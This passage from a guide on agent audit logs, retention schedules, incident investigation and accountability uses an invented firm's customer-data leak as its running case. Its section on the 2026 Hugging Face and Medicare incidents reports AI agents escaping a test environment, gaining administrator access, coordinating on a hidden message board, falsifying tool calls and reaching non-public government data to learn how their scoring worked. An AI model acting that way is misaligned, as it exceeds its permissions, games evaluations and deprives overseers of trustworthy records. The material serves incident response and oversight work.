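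The log also records how staff behave, including what Maya Reid asked, when she worked and how many seconds she spent on each approval. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights found a violation of an employee's right to private life and correspondence. The national courts had failed to establish, among other things, whether his employer had told him in advance that it might monitor his messages, and how closely. The firm should therefore tell staff what the log contains, who may read it and why. If the firm later used an AI system to rate salespeople from the log, that system could be high-risk, because Annex III covers evaluating workers' performance.

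The GDPR allows organisations to keep personal data only as long as they need it for its purpose, but sets no fixed period. It also gives people a right to know how an organisation uses their data. In *Pankki S* (2023), a man wanted to know who at his bank had looked up his records. The EU's Court of Justice held that he was entitled to the dates and purposes of the lookups, but generally not to the employees' names. A customer of the invented firm could make a similar request about an agent's lookups. The firm could answer only if it had logged the purpose of each lookup and could search the log by customer.

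### Four remedies and what they cost an investigator

**Redaction** removes sensitive values before the gateway writes the entry. Software can recognise card numbers and many keys by their format, but will miss a password in the middle of a sentence. Redaction can also remove too much. If it had deleted `"filter": "all"` from the record of 12 May, the data owner could not have seen that the agent requested every customer. Nobody can restore a redacted value from the log, so redaction suits passwords and keys, which an investigator rarely needs to read.

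**A fingerprint in place of the content** lets an investigator check a suspected value without storing the value itself. An ordinary hash is too weak for short values. A London phone number has eight digits after the 020, which makes 100 million combinations, and a computer that tests 10 million a second would find the right one within ten seconds. The gateway should use a keyed hash, which nobody can compute without a secret key. The entry for the bakery's phone number might then look like this:

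```json
{
  "record_id": "ACT-90117",
  "tool": "update_customer",
  "inputs": {
    "customer_id": "C-2291",
    "phone": "keyed-hash:7c1e...04ba"
  },
  "content": "encrypted-store/ACT-90117"
}
```

If the bakery complains about a wrong number, an investigator can compute the keyed hash of that number and check whether the agent entered it. If nobody knows which number the agent entered, the hash won't reveal it. The entry is still personal data because the customer ID links it to the bakery's record, which names people.

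**Separate encrypted storage** keeps the full content out of the main log. The `content` field above points to it. Most questions can be answered from the main log alone, so most readers never see the customer data. If the hash chain covers only the entry with the keyed hash, the firm can delete the content later and the chain will still verify. However, investigators have to wait for someone else to release the decryption key, and if the firm loses that key, it can no longer read the evidence.

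**Logged access** means each reader gives a reason and leaves an entry they can't edit. This discourages people from looking up colleagues and customers out of curiosity. It also slows urgent work, so the firm might let an investigator open the content at once and have someone review the access the next day. The access log needs its own restrictions, because a suspect who can read it will learn of the investigation.

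For the export of 12 May, the main log needs only the filter, the count and the destination. But if Owen Pike had exported a single region, the firm would need to know which customers to warn, and rerunning the filter might not identify them because the database may have changed since. The gateway can put the list of customer IDs in the encrypted store, where even 1,900 IDs take up less than 20 kilobytes.

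### An example retention schedule

Retention periods should be based on how long problems take to surface. The firm reviews its connector approval every six months, so it should keep action records for at least that long. It should delete content sooner because content is more sensitive. Records with different retention periods need separate storage areas, because a six-year lock on everything would stop the firm from deleting content after 90 days.

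The firm also needs a way to suspend deletion when it discovers an incident or expects a legal claim. Otherwise, it would delete the content from 12 May on 10 August, perhaps during the investigation.

The schedule below assumes a private company in England whose agent is not a high-risk system. The second column lists legal minimums, and the third lists the firm's own choices.

| Record | Legal minimum | Firm's choice | Reason for the choice |
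|---|---|---|---|
| Install approvals, waivers and policy changes | None | 6 years after they end | Most contract claims in England must start within six years of the breach |
| Action records without content, including refusals and timeouts | None, but 6 months for a high-risk system once the EU duties apply | 12 months | Covers two reviews of the connector |
| Prompts, inputs and results in the encrypted store | None, but 6 months if they form part of a high-risk system's automatic logs | 90 days | Limits the amount of customer data in storage |
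| Log of who read the logs | None | 24 months | Outlasts the action records, so misuse can still come to light |
| Documentation of a personal data breach | Required, with no fixed period | 6 years | Covers most later claims |
| Invoices and other tax records that an agent creates | 6 years from the end of the accounting period | The same | The firm has no reason to keep them longer |

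## Investigating an incident with the records

At 08:40 UTC on 13 May, an accountant at Calder Flooring writes to Owen Pike at the invented firm. She has received a file of the firm's customers from his address and thinks he meant it for someone else. The file is the 12 May export of all 1,900 customer records, which contain contact details for 4,180 people.

### The order of work

An investigation has nine steps:

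1. Preserve the logs. Suspend scheduled deletion and copy whatever lies outside write-once storage, such as the conversation with the agent and the files in its workspace.
2. Withdraw access. Revoke the agent's tokens and check that a test call fails.
3. Fix the time window. It runs from the last time someone confirmed that the setup was right until access stopped.
4. Collect records from every system, including those that vendors run.
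5. Build one timeline, in one time zone, with the source of each entry.
6. Compare each action with the authority for it.
7. Find the people affected.
8. Notify them.
9. Correct the gate that failed, and test the correction.

The first two steps, preserving evidence and stopping the agent, can conflict. Deleting the agent's account or rebuilding its machine may destroy evidence, but an agent that keeps running while someone copies files can do more harm. The administrator should therefore suspend the agent, revoke its tokens, and leave everything else as it is. If the logs are in write-once storage, most of the work of preserving evidence is already done.

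Notification comes late in the list because the firm has to know whom to notify, but the legal 72-hour deadline for notifying the regulator starts when the firm becomes aware of the problem. That happened on a Wednesday morning, so the deadline is 08:40 UTC on Saturday 16 May. The GDPR lets a firm supply the facts in stages, so the first notice can go out while the investigation continues.

### Reconstructing 12 May

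The head of security leads the inquiry instead of the reviewer who approved the connector, who would be checking their own decision. An administrator revokes the agents' tokens for the database and the mail service, and a test call fails at 09:05, confirming that the tokens no longer work. The firm also asks the database vendor in writing to keep its logs, which the vendor might otherwise delete after a few weeks.

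The window opens on 3 March, the last time anyone compared the connector's tools with their purpose. If it opened on 12 May, the investigators would miss the vendor's update. They combine records from six sources into this timeline:

| Time (UTC) | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March, 14:20 | The reviewer approves the connector with two tools and a limit of one record per call | Approval record |
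| 20 April, 06:00 | The gateway fetches a list that includes `export_customers` | Gateway |
| 12 May, 09:16 | Owen asks which customers have no email address | Agent's application |
| 12 May, 09:17 | The agent exports 1,900 records | Gateway and database |
| 12 May, 09:21 | Owen asks the agent to send the list to "Calder", so they can post brochures | Agent's application |
| 12 May, 09:22 | An address book search returns Calder Print and Calder Flooring | Gateway |
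| 12 May, 09:23 | Owen approves the email six seconds after the prompt appears | Approval record |
| 12 May, 09:23 | The file goes to Calder Flooring | Gateway and mail server |
| 13 May, 08:40 | Calder Flooring reports the mistake | Owen's mailbox |

The mail server logs times in British Summer Time, so its entry for the email is stamped 10:23. Anyone who merged the logs without converting the times would think the email was delayed for an hour after Owen approved it. Clocks can also drift by seconds or minutes. Investigators can measure the drift by finding an event that two systems logged.

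Next, the investigators check whether each action was authorized. The export was not, because the approval of 3 March covered neither the tool nor the number of records exported. The gateway allowed the export because it checked only the connector's name.

The email is harder to judge. Owen approved it, and the matching hashes show that the message sent was the one he approved. But the stored copy of his prompt shows only the recipient's address, a subject line and the file name `customer_list.csv`. It did not mention that the file had 1,900 rows, that only 143 customers lacked an email address, or that the search had found a second Calder. His approval covers sending that file to that address, but it is poor evidence that he knew what the file contained.

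The agent's workspace holds both the full export and a correct list of 143 customers, but no record shows why the agent attached the export. The firm also can't see what Calder Flooring did with the file, because the firm's logs end at its own mail server. It can ask the accountant to delete the file and confirm in writing that nobody copied or forwarded it, but it can't verify her answer.

To find the people affected, the firm matches the 1,900 customer IDs in the encrypted store against a database backup from the night of 12 May. Most of the 4,180 people have a work phone number and email address on record, but 310 are sole traders whose records give a home address. The firm notifies the regulator and tells the sole traders first, since they face the greater risk. The GDPR requires a firm to tell people directly only when a breach is likely to put them at high risk, though the firm may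 choose to tell the others too.

Three corrections follow from the timeline. The gateway must check every tool against the list in the approval. The prompt for an email with an attachment must show how many records the file contains and which other recipients matched. A nightly query must report calls that fall outside their approval. The firm then repeats the calls of 12 May in a test system with invented customers and restores the agents' access only once the gateway blocks the export.

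It also searches the database's log for other exports since 20 April and finds two, on 28 April and 6 May. The gateway's records show which salespeople were behind them, and neither file left its workspace.

### The same inquiry with a shared account and no version

Suppose the sales team still used the shared account `crm-connector`, and the gateway logged only that account. The approval of 3 March says "customer database connector, approved", and the firm never computed fingerprints of the tool list. The investigators would get much less far:

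| Question | With full records | With a shared account and no version |
|---|---|---|
| How many records left, when, and to whom? | 1,900, on 12 May, to Calder Flooring | The same, from the database and the mail server |
| Who asked for the export? | Owen Pike | Probably Owen, since the times match, but other agents were at work in the same minute |
| Did the approval cover the export tool? | No, it lists two other tools | Unknown, since the record names no tools |
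| When did the tool appear? | 20 April | The firm has only the vendor's word |
| Who made the exports of 28 April and 6 May? | Two named salespeople | Unknown |
| Did those two files leave the firm? | No | Unknown, because nobody knows whose workspace held them |

The investigators could still describe the email to Calder Flooring fairly well. But the firm would have to treat both earlier exports as possible breaches, and might have to report three incidents instead of one. The reviewer might also remember approving only lookups while the vendor insisted the approval covered the whole connector, and no record would show who was right.

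### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Two of the best-documented agent incidents of 2026 began in OpenAI's internal testing. In June, an agent reached non-public files on an Australian health statistics portal. In July, agents broke out of a test environment and into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Neither organisation had installed a connector for these agents or approved their access. Investigators still had to follow much the same steps as they would for an approved office connector, using far larger and less orderly records.

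Hugging Face discovered the intrusion on its own systems and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company used AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events in hours instead of days. The company first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked requests that contained real attack commands, so it ran a freely downloadable model on its own machines. Any firm that plans to use AI for this work should test the model on old logs before an incident.

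OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 describes earlier signs of trouble. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents using an internal software server as an improvised message board. On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after that server failed, responders found an unauthorised account and signs that agents had gained administrator access. They preserved the server's storage and revoked the agents' credentials, and cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. The leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet understand what the message board meant. A better log would not have solved this problem, because responders already had the evidence.

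Agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's systems on 11 July. OpenAI connected its own agents to the intrusion on 20 July, after another internal alert. The files its responders had preserved included Hugging Face credentials, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the intrusion. OpenAI's server name and an outside storage account also appeared in both companies' investigations. The companies made the connection by comparing their records, much as a firm checks its gateway's log against a vendor's.

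### What METR and Redwood could count and check

OpenAI then gave outside researchers access to some of its records. Two came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe six days of work at OpenAI's premises with two main sets of records:

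| Records | How OpenAI selected them | Gaps |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 million entries from the main message board, which made up more than 70,000 messages and files | It copied the board on 20 July | Messages that agents exchanged elsewhere, and anything they may have deleted or changed before the copy |
| About 1,300 transcripts, each of one agent's run, with its reasoning | It searched first for signs of the intrusion, then for any use of the board | The times of individual actions, and small parts of most transcripts |

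The figure of about 1,200 agents comes from a text search that anyone with the files could repeat. OpenAI searched the transcripts of 7 to 13 July for the board's location and found it in 1,196, of which 1,074 came from an internal research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. The figure of about 700 participants in the attack is less certain because it depends on judging from agents' behaviour whether they were taking part or only reading about the attack. Wijk and colleagues describe the participants as the great majority of the agents using the board on the afternoon of 11 July.

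To check that the transcripts were nearly complete, the researchers drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. Because many transcripts had small gaps, they estimated that the transcripts captured a little over 90% of what agents did on the board. The invented firm could likewise draw 100 requests at random from the database's log and look for each one in the gateway's log.

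The transcripts included only approximate start and end times, so the researchers had to estimate when each action took place. They checked their estimates against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 tool calls. If a gateway records the exact time of every call, investigators don't need to estimate.

The researchers could not establish several things:

- They could not rule out that agents had altered the transcripts. More than 7% contained tool calls that agents had deliberately falsified. All the cases they found were small experiments and easy to spot.
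- They could not rule out changes to the message board either. Agents had gained administrator access to the servers behind it by 19 July, a day before OpenAI made the copy.
- They could not question the internal model that had done most of the work, because OpenAI had locked it away from its own researchers too.
- They could not search OpenAI's systems directly and had to ask for each set of data.

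The investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, using about $400,000 in usage credits that OpenAI provided. One of these agents missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The agents reading the transcripts also often accepted the point of view of the agents they were investigating. A firm that uses AI to analyse its logs should have a person check a sample of its conclusions against the original entries.

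The agreement with OpenAI limited the inquiry to seven questions and excluded OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants such inquiries to cover more, including whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the developer's countermeasures would work. METR expects a full investigation of that kind to take weeks or months.

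Investigators with different records also reached different conclusions about the agents' motives. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions from logs on a sandbox the agents had used. The company inferred that the agents wanted to steal the solutions to their test (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*). Wijk and colleagues, who could also read the agents' messages and reasoning, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked. An agent's stated reasoning can mislead, as an earlier section explained, but the messages agents sent to coordinate their work are evidence of what they were trying to do.

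### The Medicare portal and the 84 days

In June, OpenAI gave an experimental agent research questions to answer from public sources, one of them about government spending on medicines in the Australian state of Victoria. The agent gained access to non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website run by the government agency Services Australia. OpenAI says it has found no evidence that anyone's medical records were accessed.

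Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts from 18 June to 10 September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives times in Australian Eastern Standard Time from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. These place the access at around 4 to 5 a.m. on 19 June, when it was still 18 June in the United States, and the email at 2:42 a.m. on 10 September. In one time zone, the interval is just under 83 days. The 84-day count combines an American date with an Australian one, the same kind of error as reading the mail server's 10:23 as UTC.

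| Stage | Length | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| From the access to OpenAI's internal record of it, by 12 August | Up to 54 days | OpenAI found it in a review of past tests that it began after the Hugging Face incident |
| From that record to the email of 10 September | 29 days | OpenAI says it was validating and investigating the facts |
| From the email to the first time staff looked at it | 35.5 hours | The email went to a public mailbox that staff checked once a day |
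| From then to a report to the national cyber security centre, on 15 September | 4 days | Agency staff were checking whether the vulnerability was real |

The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* gives OpenAI's explanation for the 29 days. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told a parliamentary committee that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and had since learned that it is better to notify with partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the breach might never have come to light without the email.

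The notice was inaccurate even though its sender had waited for more facts. The email said OpenAI had found no evidence that the agent accessed credentials. But OpenAI said in its 28 September statement, reproduced in part in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), that the agent did retrieve credentials. An agency that relied on the email might have seen no need to replace them. A notice should separate what the sender has confirmed from what it hasn't checked yet, and recommend precautions for both. Calder Flooring's accountant told the firm enough to start in one short email.

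The public still doesn't know why the government's systems missed the access. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine this, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). In November, the government published 18 recommendations from a review but not its findings, as Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports. One recommendation is to consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a fixed time.

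A firm can shorten the later stages by arranging contacts in advance. The approval record for each service its agents reach can name a security contact and a phone number, and someone can test both at each review. The firm's own address for incident reports should alert a person at any hour.

### Two failures of approved connectors

In August 2025, a thief stole access tokens from Drift, Salesloft's chat tool for sales teams. Many firms had approved Drift and connected it to their customer databases at Salesforce. The thief used the tokens to export data from those databases. The case shows the risk of a vendor holding tokens for hundreds of customers, although no AI agent made a mistake.

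Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported that the exports ran from about 8 August to at least 18 August and counted more than 700 organisations that might be affected. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August. The thief had deleted the export jobs, but Google found the logs intact, so customers could still look up what the thief had queried.

One of those customers, the internet company Cloudflare, published a timeline that dates the theft of its data to between 12 and 17 August and the notice it received to 23 August. The stolen data included the text of customer support cases. Cloudflare searched its copy of that text, found 104 of its own API tokens and replaced them all. It could tell from its records what the thief took but couldn't know how the thief would use it, so it advised customers to treat any password or key they had ever sent to its support staff as stolen.

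Comparing these exports with the approvals would not have shown anything wrong if the approvals named only the application and its scopes. The requests used valid tokens for an approved application and stayed within its permissions. An investigator would need other details, such as an unfamiliar network address or an unusual volume of data. A condition such as the invented firm's limit of one record per call would help if the database enforces it, since a thief with a token has no reason to go through the firm's gateway.

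Salesloft later reported that an intruder had been in its account on GitHub, a service for storing code, between March and June. For Salesloft, the period to investigate therefore began about five months before the exports. A customer that looked only at its own logs would have dated the start of the incident to August.

The second case resembles the email to Calder Flooring, because data reached the wrong companies without any theft. Asana, which makes project management software, released an MCP server on 1 May 2025. On 4 June, it found a bug that could have shown one customer's data to another customer's users, and took the server offline. The bug had been there for up to 34 days, and Asana said about 1,000 customers were affected.

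A customer that had approved this connector could have kept perfect records of its own agents' calls and still not known whether its data had leaked. If another company's agent received the data, that call would be in Asana's log or the other company's. For connectors that many customers share, the contract should therefore require the vendor to search its own logs after an incident and report which of the customer's records went to whom.

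### A drill with ten past actions

A firm can find out whether its records are good enough before it needs them. The drill takes an afternoon:

1. Draw ten agent actions at random from the past six months. Use the logs of the outside services, because the gateway's log leaves out any action that bypassed the gateway.
2. Give the list to someone who didn't build the system, with the access that an investigator would have.
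3. For each action, time how long that person takes to name whom the agent was acting for, who or what approved the action, and the approval that covers this tool and these inputs.
4. Stop after 15 minutes per action and write down what was missing.

Ten random actions will mostly be lookups. A second draw, limited to emails, exports and changes, tests the records that matter most after an incident. The invented firm's first drill might produce these results:

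| Result | Actions | Time for each |
|---|---|---|
| Person, approver and approval all identified | 7 | 2 to 9 minutes |
| Approval found, but it had expired before the action | 1 | 6 minutes |
| Approver named without a role, and no longer at the firm | 1 | Stopped at 15 minutes |
| No gateway record for the database request | 1 | Stopped at 15 minutes |

The gateway should have blocked the call made under the expired approval, although the records captured it correctly. The approver now has to decide whether to renew the approval. The firm can look up the departed approver's role in its staff records and start storing each approver's role with the decision. The request without a gateway record may have been a harmless retry, or it may have come from an agent working outside the gateway, so the firm should preserve the logs and begin an investigation.

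A perfect score on ten actions is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 26%, by the same calculation as for planted requests. Four perfect drills in a year, with 40 actions in total, would lower that upper limit to about 7%.

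## Who is accountable when an approved agent causes harm

On 12 May, Owen Pike of the invented firm approved the email that sent 1,900 customer records to the wrong company. He didn't add the export tool, write the rule that let it run, or design the prompt that left out the size of the file. A director in a hurry might still conclude that he is accountable, because the log holds his approval and nobody else at the firm clicked "Approve" that day.

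Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor must justify their conduct to a forum that can question and judge them, with possible consequences. A name in a log identifies a possible actor, but not which conduct that person must explain or to whom. The reviewer may have to explain the install approval to the head of security, while the firm has to explain the breach to the data protection regulator.

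### What a recorded approval proves

"Owen approved it" can mean any of four things, and the log supports only one of them directly.

| Claim | What the log shows | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Owen clicked "Approve" | His account approved this message at 09:23 | A passkey signature, or his own confirmation, to rule out someone else using his session |
| He understood the request | The text of the prompt, and six seconds before the click | An interview, whether he opened the file, and how he handled similar requests |
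| He had the authority and time to refuse | His role, and the number of prompts he faced that day | The rules on refusing, his deadlines, and what happened after earlier refusals |
| He ought to answer for the result | Nothing directly | What his job required, what he could have prevented, and what others knew and controlled |

Surapani and colleagues distinguish two levels of non-repudiation. Key-holder non-repudiation proves that the holder of a private key produced a signature, which existing methods do reliably. Intent non-repudiation would also prove that the person understood and intended the particular effect. They call intent non-repudiation an open problem because a person approves a task in words, and a model then turns it into tool calls through a process that leaves no cryptographic record.

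They argue that more cryptography can't close that gap, and that an organisation has to either involve a person in the consequential call itself or use formal methods to prove that the call falls within the original instruction. The firm did ask Owen about the email itself, but that didn't establish what he intended because the prompt didn't show what the file contained.

Past behaviour can help show whether someone understood a request. Ojewale and colleagues imagine a health system in which an AI assistant drafts visit notes and clinicians are supposed to review and edit them. After a series of delayed follow-ups, investigators need to know how often clinicians accepted the drafts with minimal edits. The firm could check Owen's approvals in the same way. If he had corrected the recipient or attachment in 15 of his last 400 emails, that would suggest he usually reads the prompts. If he had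 approved all 400 within a few seconds each, his click on 12 May would be weak evidence that he read that prompt, though most of the 400 emails were probably harmless.

Even if Owen formally has the right to refuse, the firm can't treat his approval as a free choice if his manager overrules every refusal, or if refusing makes him miss a deadline that can't be extended.

People have to judge whether Owen should answer for the result, because the log doesn't record it. They usually ask whether someone's act or omission contributed to the harm, and whether that person intended it or failed to take reasonable care. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns against confusing responsibility with liability, particularly the legal duty to pay compensation. The firm may have to pay compensation even if no employee was at fault, and Owen may owe an explanation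 without being liable for any money.

### Why habitual approval weakens the evidence

NIST argues that asking a person to approve each new tool or data source can undermine the accountability and non-repudiation it is meant to provide, even though every request leaves a record of consent. Users who are asked too often learn to click "allow" out of habit, just to keep the work moving. NIST compares this to an attack in which a thief who has a password floods its owner with login notifications until the owner approves one without thinking.

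NIST offers an analogy and no measurements, but Anthropic's experiment, in which testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, suggests the same thing. Habit makes a click weaker evidence of what the person intended, though not of who clicked. It also gives the person a credible denial: "I approve 200 of these a day, and I didn't know what that one did." An employer that designed the workflow would find this hard to rebut, since the 200 approvals would be in its own log.

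NIST mentions a form of plan approval, which it calls a "flight plan", as one remedy. It would give Owen fewer requests to approve out of habit, but he would still need to see what was in the file before the file left the firm.

### What each party could have known and prevented

The firm's IT operations manager designed the gateway's workflow. The manager decided that the gateway would check only a connector's name, wrote the rule that allowed all reads through approved connectors, and chose what the prompts display.

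| Party | Could have known | Could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Sales manager, who requested the connector | That salespeople sometimes want lists as well as single records | Told the team that the approval covered only single lookups |
| Reviewer | That the vendor could add tools after 3 March | Asked whether the gateway would enforce the list of approved tools |
| Data owner | That the agreement covered one customer at a time, but not that the software ignored this limit | Asked for a test in which a bulk request failed |
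| IT operations manager | That any new read tool would run without approval, and that prompts omitted file sizes | Made the gateway compare tools with the approval, limited the number of records, and improved the prompt |
| Vendor | That customers had approved the connector before it had an export tool | Given notice, or left the new tool off until each customer enabled it |
| Owen | That the address on the screen belonged to a flooring company | Refused the email and corrected the recipient |

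The IT operations manager has the most to explain. This manager knew how the gateway worked before the vendor changed anything, and could have prevented both the export and the uninformative prompt. But the same questions apply to the manager as to Owen. If the manager had asked for two weeks to add a tool check and a director had refused, the director would have to explain that decision.

The reviewer approved two tools, with a limit of one record per call, as the log shows. The reviewer did not approve the export, but should explain why nobody tested whether the gateway enforced these terms. The vendor couldn't have known what each customer's data owner had agreed to, but it knew it was adding bulk export to a connector that had offered only lookups, and it could have sent a short notice with little effort.

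Judging Owen's share of the responsibility requires separating two errors. He could have noticed the wrong recipient, because the address was on his screen, but he couldn't have discovered from the prompt that the file held 1,900 records instead of 143. Even if he had picked the right company, Calder Print, it would have received the details of customers he never meant to include.

### Many hands

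None of the six parties both intended the transfer and controlled everything that led to it. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands, an idea AIhub credits to Dennis Thompson. In a complex organisation, responsibility for an outcome can spread across so many people that no individual seems accountable.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) discusses how the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of "many hands" to computing. She lists it as one of four barriers to accountability, along with software bugs, the habit of blaming the computer, and companies that claim ownership of software without accepting liability for it. Her example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. So many programmers, executives and others had contributed to the machine that the responsibility of key individuals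 became hard to see.

Several parties may still share responsibility, and the invented firm's dated records of who knew what make it possible to separate their contributions. This is hardest when the parties belong to different organisations. Ojewale and colleagues note that failures in AI supply chains often emerge where organisations and systems meet, and the export tool appeared at one such point. The vendor had no duty to wait for a new review, and the gateway had no check that would have required one.

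### If the reviewer had a warning, or 300 requests

If the vendor had emailed the reviewer on 13 April to announce the export tool, the reviewer would have had a week before the update to block the tool or suspend the connector, and another 22 days before Owen's export. Doing nothing in that time would have been a serious failure by the reviewer, and the vendor would have been less accountable.

Before holding the reviewer responsible because of the warning, the firm would need to check whether the email reached a mailbox the reviewer read, whether it clearly described a bulk export, and whether the reviewer had the power to suspend the connector. If the reviewer forwarded the email to the IT operations manager the same day and asked for a block, most of the responsibility would move to the manager.

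Now suppose the reviewer had 300 requests on 3 March. A 7.5-hour working day would allow 90 seconds for each. Comparing the tools with the stated purpose and consulting the data owner might take 45 minutes per request, so one person would need 30 working days to review all 300. An approval under these conditions would show that the request passed through the reviewer's queue, but not that anyone reviewed it properly.

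However, a heavy workload excuses only the mistakes it causes. The connector offered two read-only tools on 3 March, so a careful review would have led to the same approval as a rushed one. The workload would matter much more if the reviewer had missed the vendor's warning among 300 items. Whoever set the workload would then have to explain why one person had so many items to review. A reviewer who hadn't reported that the queue was impossible would also have to explain why, unless earlier complaints had brought no change.

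### The case for naming an approver

People who expect to answer for a harm have a strong reason to prevent it. If no named person is responsible for the decision, the reviewer and the data owner can each assume that the other checked the limits, and neither learns otherwise until the records have left. A customer whose home address reached Calder Flooring also needs a person who can explain what happened and answer questions, not just an apology from "the system."

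Naming each decision's approver in writing before anything goes wrong also protects junior staff, because the firm can't choose a convenient culprit afterwards.

This argument works best for decisions that people make rarely and with time to think, such as approving a connector. It is weaker for approving the two-hundredth prompt of the day. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, knowing about past incidents didn't make developers more careful, and fear of consequences may not restore attention lost to a heavy workload.

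### The approver as a crumple zone

Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but in this case blaming the nearest human operator protects the system's reputation.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator for the water level in a crucial tank, so operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Less than two weeks later, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error. Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes, but points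 out that plant managers had ignored recurring faults and that designers had created the misleading display. When people say "human error", she writes, they generally mean the operator's error, not the designer's.

Her second example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots responded wrongly to the stall that followed. Under the certification rules, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the plane then crashes, the failure can only be the pilot's. A firm makes the same mistake if it counts its approval gate as working whenever a prompt appears, because it would then conclude that the gate worked on 12 May and only Owen failed.

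Thompson (2017) observes in *Designing Responsibility* that people naturally look for individuals to blame when something goes wrong. Elish expects misplaced blame to appear mainly in the immediate aftermath of a publicised accident. She gives the Therac-25 as a counterexample. The public learned of the overdoses nearly two years after the first one. By then investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer, and the press blamed the machine instead of its operators. A firm can reduce the risk of misplaced blame by not naming anyone in its first statement about an incident.

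Operators who appear to be in a moral crumple zone can still be at fault. In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while a safety driver sat at the wheel. Uber's software had misidentified the pedestrian, and the car's own automatic braking was off. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. Prosecutors later found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, while the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. This looks like a moral crumple zone, but US accident investigators found that the driver had been watching her phone. They also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly.

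AIhub argues that Elish's concept "only goes so far". Its essay says that operators also prevent most failures through unnoticed corrections, and that the AI gets the credit for the resulting reliability. A firm that logs only completed calls would hide this work. If Owen had refused five calls with wrong recipients in April, any fair assessment of his mistake in May would include those refusals.

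### The case for holding the organisation responsible

The firm chose the agent, the connector, the permissions and the number of reviewers, and it benefits from the time the agent saves. Surapani and colleagues assign operational responsibility to the deployer for reasons like these. An individual reviewer can't redesign the gateway, hire a colleague or compensate the 4,180 people whose contact details were in the 1,900 customer records.

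Some laws take a similar view. Because the firm decides why and how it uses the customer data, the GDPR treats it as the "controller", the main party answerable to the regulator. People harmed by a violation can claim compensation from the controller. They can also claim from a vendor that handles data on its behalf, but only if the vendor broke its own legal duties or departed from the firm's lawful instructions. For defective products, many countries go further and make the producer pay even if it took reasonable care, because the producer is usually best placed to prevent the harm and bear its cost.

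The objection to holding the firm responsible is that it can pay a fine without anyone inside it changing anything. Blaming the firm can also hide the role of the director who refused the tool check, just as effectively as blaming Owen, who gave the approval.

Bovens's definition suggests that both the firm and the individuals can be held accountable, because one incident can involve several forums. The firm should answer to its customers and the regulator for the whole outcome. Inside the firm, each person should answer for the decisions they controlled, judged by what they knew at the time. Owen would have to explain why he accepted an address he could have recognised as wrong, but he would not have to answer for the export tool's existence.

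### When software gave the approval

No one saw the export call. The gateway allowed it under the rule `reads-through-approved-connectors`, which worked as written. The IT operations manager wrote the rule and therefore has to explain why it didn't limit the number of records.

Nobody chooses the individual mistakes of a model that approves actions, but someone chose the model, set limits on what it may approve, and accepted its error rate. Anthropic's classifier, for example, missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted. If a firm's agents attempted 20 such actions a month and its approver had the same miss rate, three or four would get through each month. The manager who accepted this rate couldn't predict which ones, but also couldn't claim that a miss was unforeseeable. The manager has to explain why the rate was acceptable and what would limit the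 damage from a miss.

Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) argue in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* that people who insert technology into their decisions can obscure their own moral responsibility for the results, a wrong they call "agency laundering". An executive who answers every question about the export with "the classifier approved it" would be doing this. Choosing an automated approver is not wrong in itself, though. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier caught 89% of the dangerous commands, far more than the human testers did. A manager who compared the two before choosing the classifier can give a good reason for that choice.

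Whoever decides what information the approver receives shares the responsibility. *Responsibility and Automated Decision Making* (2023), a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, notes that a computer can only process data it is equipped to receive. An approver that never receives the results of an address book search can't detect that two companies are called Calder. If the firm built the approver that way, the designer has to explain the omission. If the vendor did, the firm has to explain why it relied on that approver for emails.

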